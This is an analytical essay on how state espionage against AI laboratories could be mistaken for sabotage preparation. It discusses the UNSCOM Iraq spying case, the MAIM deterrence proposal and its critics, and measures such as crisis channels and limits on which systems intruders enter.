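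A defender could infer much less from the choice of target if the intrusion were at an AI laboratory. A spy would want the laboratory's records, a thief would want its models, and a saboteur would want to stop its training runs. If all three are about equally likely to choose the laboratory, the estimate stays at 10%. Investigators would have to work out which systems the intruder had entered, and they might miss some.

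### States usually put up with espionage

Buchanan's critics have a good historical case. Jon Lindsay, one of the book's reviewers in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), pointed out that states hit by large espionage campaigns had done nothing, imposed economic sanctions or retaliated quietly. Even when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, it did not start a war.

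Lindsay also argued that spies have reason to avoid attacks, because a failed attack exposes the methods they use to collect intelligence, and they may prefer to keep collecting. Discovering an intrusion can even calm a dispute, if it shows a government that its rival has penetrated its forces so thoroughly that the government would lose a war. Lindsay cited war games in which American officials and officers avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective.

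Buchanan agreed that no state had ever answered a cyberattack with a military strike. The closest case came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Buchanan replied to Lindsay that officials often think about spying in military terms. When Russian hackers stole large amounts of unclassified American data in the late 1990s, the deputy defense secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

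The long record of restraint is strong evidence about peacetime espionage but weaker evidence about a crisis between the United States and China. As Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020, the two countries had not had a military crisis since they developed serious hacking forces in the mid-2000s. The Chinese military texts that Buchanan and Cunningham read did not discuss the danger that a rival might mistake spying for preparation to attack, and one from 2013 described cyber reconnaissance as unlikely to start a war. American officials knew of the danger but were confident they could manage it. Each government could therefore enter a crisis expecting the other to tolerate its intrusions.

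AI could also raise the stakes of an intrusion. If both governments came to believe that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, they might value a training cluster more than almost any network where they have tolerated spies.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

Intelligence services can create the same suspicion by adding their own intelligence gathering to inspections. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 1991, needed help from governments. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence such as satellite photographs and defectors' tips. Iraq kept hiding things, and UNSCOM eventually began to eavesdrop.

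Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial equipment that recorded the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. Early in 1998 the United States took over the operation and automated it. The forces that hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, so the messages could help someone find either a hidden archive or Saddam himself.

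American technicians also hid antennas in equipment they had installed for UNSCOM and used them to intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders. They did this without UNSCOM's knowledge, to gather information unrelated to its mandate, according to a Washington Post report described in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and insisted that all of it was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

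On December 15, 1998, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. He withdrew the inspectors for their safety, and the next day the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes. WSWS's *UN inspectors in Iraq helped spy for the CIA* (1999) says that American planners used intelligence from the inspectors to choose targets in an attempt to kill Saddam. WSWS is a socialist website hostile to American policy, and its article is a secondhand summary of reports in the Boston Globe and the Washington Post. But the claim is plausible, because messages from Saddam's guards would have been useful for that. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials had denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam and called the intelligence they received a byproduct of inspections.

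The bombing ended the inspections before most of these reports appeared, and Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. The reports may have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility, in the words of the Arms Control Association, and they made it much harder to revive. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) instead blames the bombing itself, Operation Desert Fox, for UNSCOM's end. The Security Council created a replacement in December 1999, with France, Russia and China abstaining, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

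By then American agencies had completed their mistaken estimate that Iraq possessed banned weapons. They might have made the same mistake with inspectors in the country, but they would have had far more evidence against it. Iraq had spent years accusing UNSCOM of spying, and had been at least partly right. A government that did not want AI inspectors in its data centers could cite this case, and the inspectors might not know enough about their own equipment to deny a charge of spying.

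### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most governments that spy on a rival's AI program would deny planning to damage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should be open about the threat. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying.

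Responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to escalate to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads the early steps. They believe that states can learn what they need to know, citing the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's dangerous project. But they also want inspections and other transparency measures, so that states do not have to rely on spying alone and do not attack data centers that merely serve customers.

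Hendrycks has since given an example of what should trigger a response: thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, which the proposal calls an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks expects the recursion to take months and to be visible from outside.

### Would spying give enough warning?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can reliably judge a rival's AI progress. He argues that they can watch chips and data centers, but that new methods may matter as much, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A laboratory might also make a breakthrough faster than foreign intelligence could detect and confirm it. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

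Even a small error rate would be dangerous. Suppose each government has a 1% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. If the errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will make this mistake within five years. They could demand stronger evidence before acting, but then they would be more likely to miss a real violation or confirm it too late.

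Three RAND analysts similarly warn that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because there is no obvious moment at which to strike. One of them, Mazarr, repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The analysts also find the threat to strike hard to believe, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

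In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty discussed earlier, argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis replies that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need the inspections first. He also expects sabotage only to delay a project, because developers can return to a saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and carried on with their projects. He would move the line to an activity that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers.

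Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most forecasters expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Mild sabotage could come first as a warning, and a state that ignored it would reveal its intentions. Deterrence could rely at first on each side's own spying, with inspections later.

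Their answer to the RAND analysts is fair for a world with no agreement, where rivals would be spying on each other and fearing the worst anyway. It is less helpful to governments that already have an agreement, because a threat of sabotage could end the access they have. Their answer to Abecassis works only if the early spying is good enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and nobody has shown that it would be.

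Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Deterrence may be the reason. But if American agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, the threat of retaliation didn't stop Chinese hackers from preparing to attack the energy sector. A similar threat over AI might prevent attacks but still leave both sides with plenty of suspicious intrusions to find.

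### What a declared policy does to an ordinary intrusion

A state caught copying a rival's scheduler logs can say that it was only checking compliance. Under MAIM, this explanation might not reassure the rival even if the rival believes it, because the intruder uses such checks to decide whether to attack.

| What a government discovers | Likely reading with no sabotage policy | Likely reading after a rival declares one |
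|---|---|---|
| An intruder copying scheduler logs | Spying, perhaps theft | Spying that may decide whether an attack follows |
| An intruder studying cooling controls | Possible preparation for an attack | Preparation for the attack the rival has threatened |
| A training run that keeps failing | Faulty chips or software | Perhaps a first warning |
| A rival laboratory isolating its network | Protection against thieves | Perhaps a bid for dominance |

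Hendrycks and Khoja write that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are already part of intelligence and cyber agencies' "mandate". If so, a defender has reason to fear sabotage even without MAIM. MAIM would still make that fear worse, because it would commit political leaders to attacks they might otherwise never approve.

The last row of the table poses a problem for laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But laboratories need many of the same protections against thieves, and if those protections let a rival see less, it might become more willing to act on a guess.

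A declared policy could have the opposite effect if the trigger were precise and both sides could observe it. A laboratory far from the trigger would have little to fear from a foreign spy, and might want the spy to see that it was complying. Abecassis's limits on chips would suit such a policy better than a ban on automated research, because automated research is likely to arrive gradually.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while improving their intelligence on them. Either side could break the promise, but while it held, an intrusion would more plausibly be just spying. Mazarr also wants AI systems that can survive an attack, as do Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. If a developer could restore its work within days, its government would have less reason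 to panic about an intruder. Backups would allow this without hiding anything, but Mazarr also suggests concealing and dispersing equipment, which would make an AI agreement harder to verify.

### Which systems to leave alone

A government that wants to verify an agreement without seeming to prepare an attack can avoid breaking into systems that are more useful to a saboteur than to an analyst.

| System | Value for verification | How a defender might read an intrusion | Sensible choice |
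|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and warning | None | Preparation for a nuclear first strike | Leave alone |
| Power and cooling controls | Low, since other sources can show a site's load | Preparation to damage the site | Leave alone |
| Job scheduler | High | Spying or preparation for sabotage | Use copies of the logs kept elsewhere, if they exist |
| Bills, email and stored reports | Moderate to high | Spying or theft | Prefer these |

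The case for making systems off limits to intrusion is strongest for nuclear systems. Buchanan and Cunningham report that Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for the United States and China to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that nuclear powers might also come to treat tampering with AI systems linked to nuclear forces as off limits. Neither idea is yet a binding rule between the two countries.

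The evidence for avoiding power and cooling controls comes from Volt Typhoon, which American analysts judged largely by the systems it targeted. Chinese analysts would probably judge American intruders the same way. But defenders can't directly see that an intruder has held back. If investigators found an intruder only in the email system, they might conclude that they had missed the rest of the intrusion.

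### Separating collectors from attackers

Governments could also assign spying and sabotage to different organisations. China's military reforms of 2015–16 did the reverse, moving the military's main units for cyber espionage and cyberattack into one force. China dissolved that force in 2024 and created a separate Cyberspace Force. In the United States, the NSA and the military's Cyber Command have shared a leader for most of Cyber Command's history.

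There is little evidence that separating intelligence collection from sabotage would reassure a rival. Code found on the rival's network doesn't show how the intruder's agencies are organised, and one agency can hand its access to another. Buchanan and Cunningham even think China's merger may have helped its leaders supervise their hackers and prevent unauthorised attacks. A better reason for separation is that it could stop a government from drifting into sabotage. If collectors had no authority to add destructive code, someone would have to ask political leaders for permission, and they could consider how the rival would react.

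UNSCOM's experience more strongly supports keeping inspectors separate from national intelligence services. Inspectors can receive tips without carrying a government's secret equipment. An AI inspectorate could buy its own instruments and let the host country examine them before each visit. Governments would lose a chance to collect intelligence, but inspectors could better answer accusations of spying.

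### Explaining a discovered intrusion in private

If a government finds an intruder during a crisis, it may have only hours to decide how to respond. The United States and Russia set up three channels for such cases: a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin, a link between their nuclear risk reduction centers, and exchanges between their technical response teams. As of 2020 the United States had no equivalent with China, only a police hotline for cybercrime and a general defense hotline, so the first officials to talk might not have understood the technical evidence.

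A channel between rivals can bring bad news. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans took this as an admission and a warning, so the meeting seems to have reduced their uncertainty by confirming their fears.

An innocent explanation would be harder to prove. The intruding government could identify the code it had planted and help remove it, which would be more convincing than a denial. But it would then lose its access, so it would probably do this only if it feared an immediate attack. Even so, a channel could give investigators time to find out whether the intruder was a government at all, as they needed to do in 1998.

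### Agreeing to tolerate some collection

The United States and the Soviet Union promised in SALT not to interfere with each other's national technical means. The promise worked well for satellites, which operated from orbit and could not easily damage what they photographed. Arnold adds that the two countries also gave each other's spies some leeway, but only tacitly, and that botched missions still caused dangerous moments.

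An agreement to tolerate hacking would have to separate acceptable purposes from unacceptable ones. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, but they did not restrict traditional espionage. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions at first, but within three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Separating the purposes would be even harder at an AI laboratory, where an intruder could learn from the same training log both that the developer had kept to a computing limit and how to train a better model.

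Governments could more easily agree to tolerate collection that can't alter anything, such as satellite imagery, measurements of a site's power use taken from outside, and interviews with employees who choose to talk. They could leave network intrusion out of the agreement and keep expelling any intruders they find. That would preserve the tacit arrangement that has kept most espionage from leading to war, without asking either government to accept foreign code in the systems that train its most important models.
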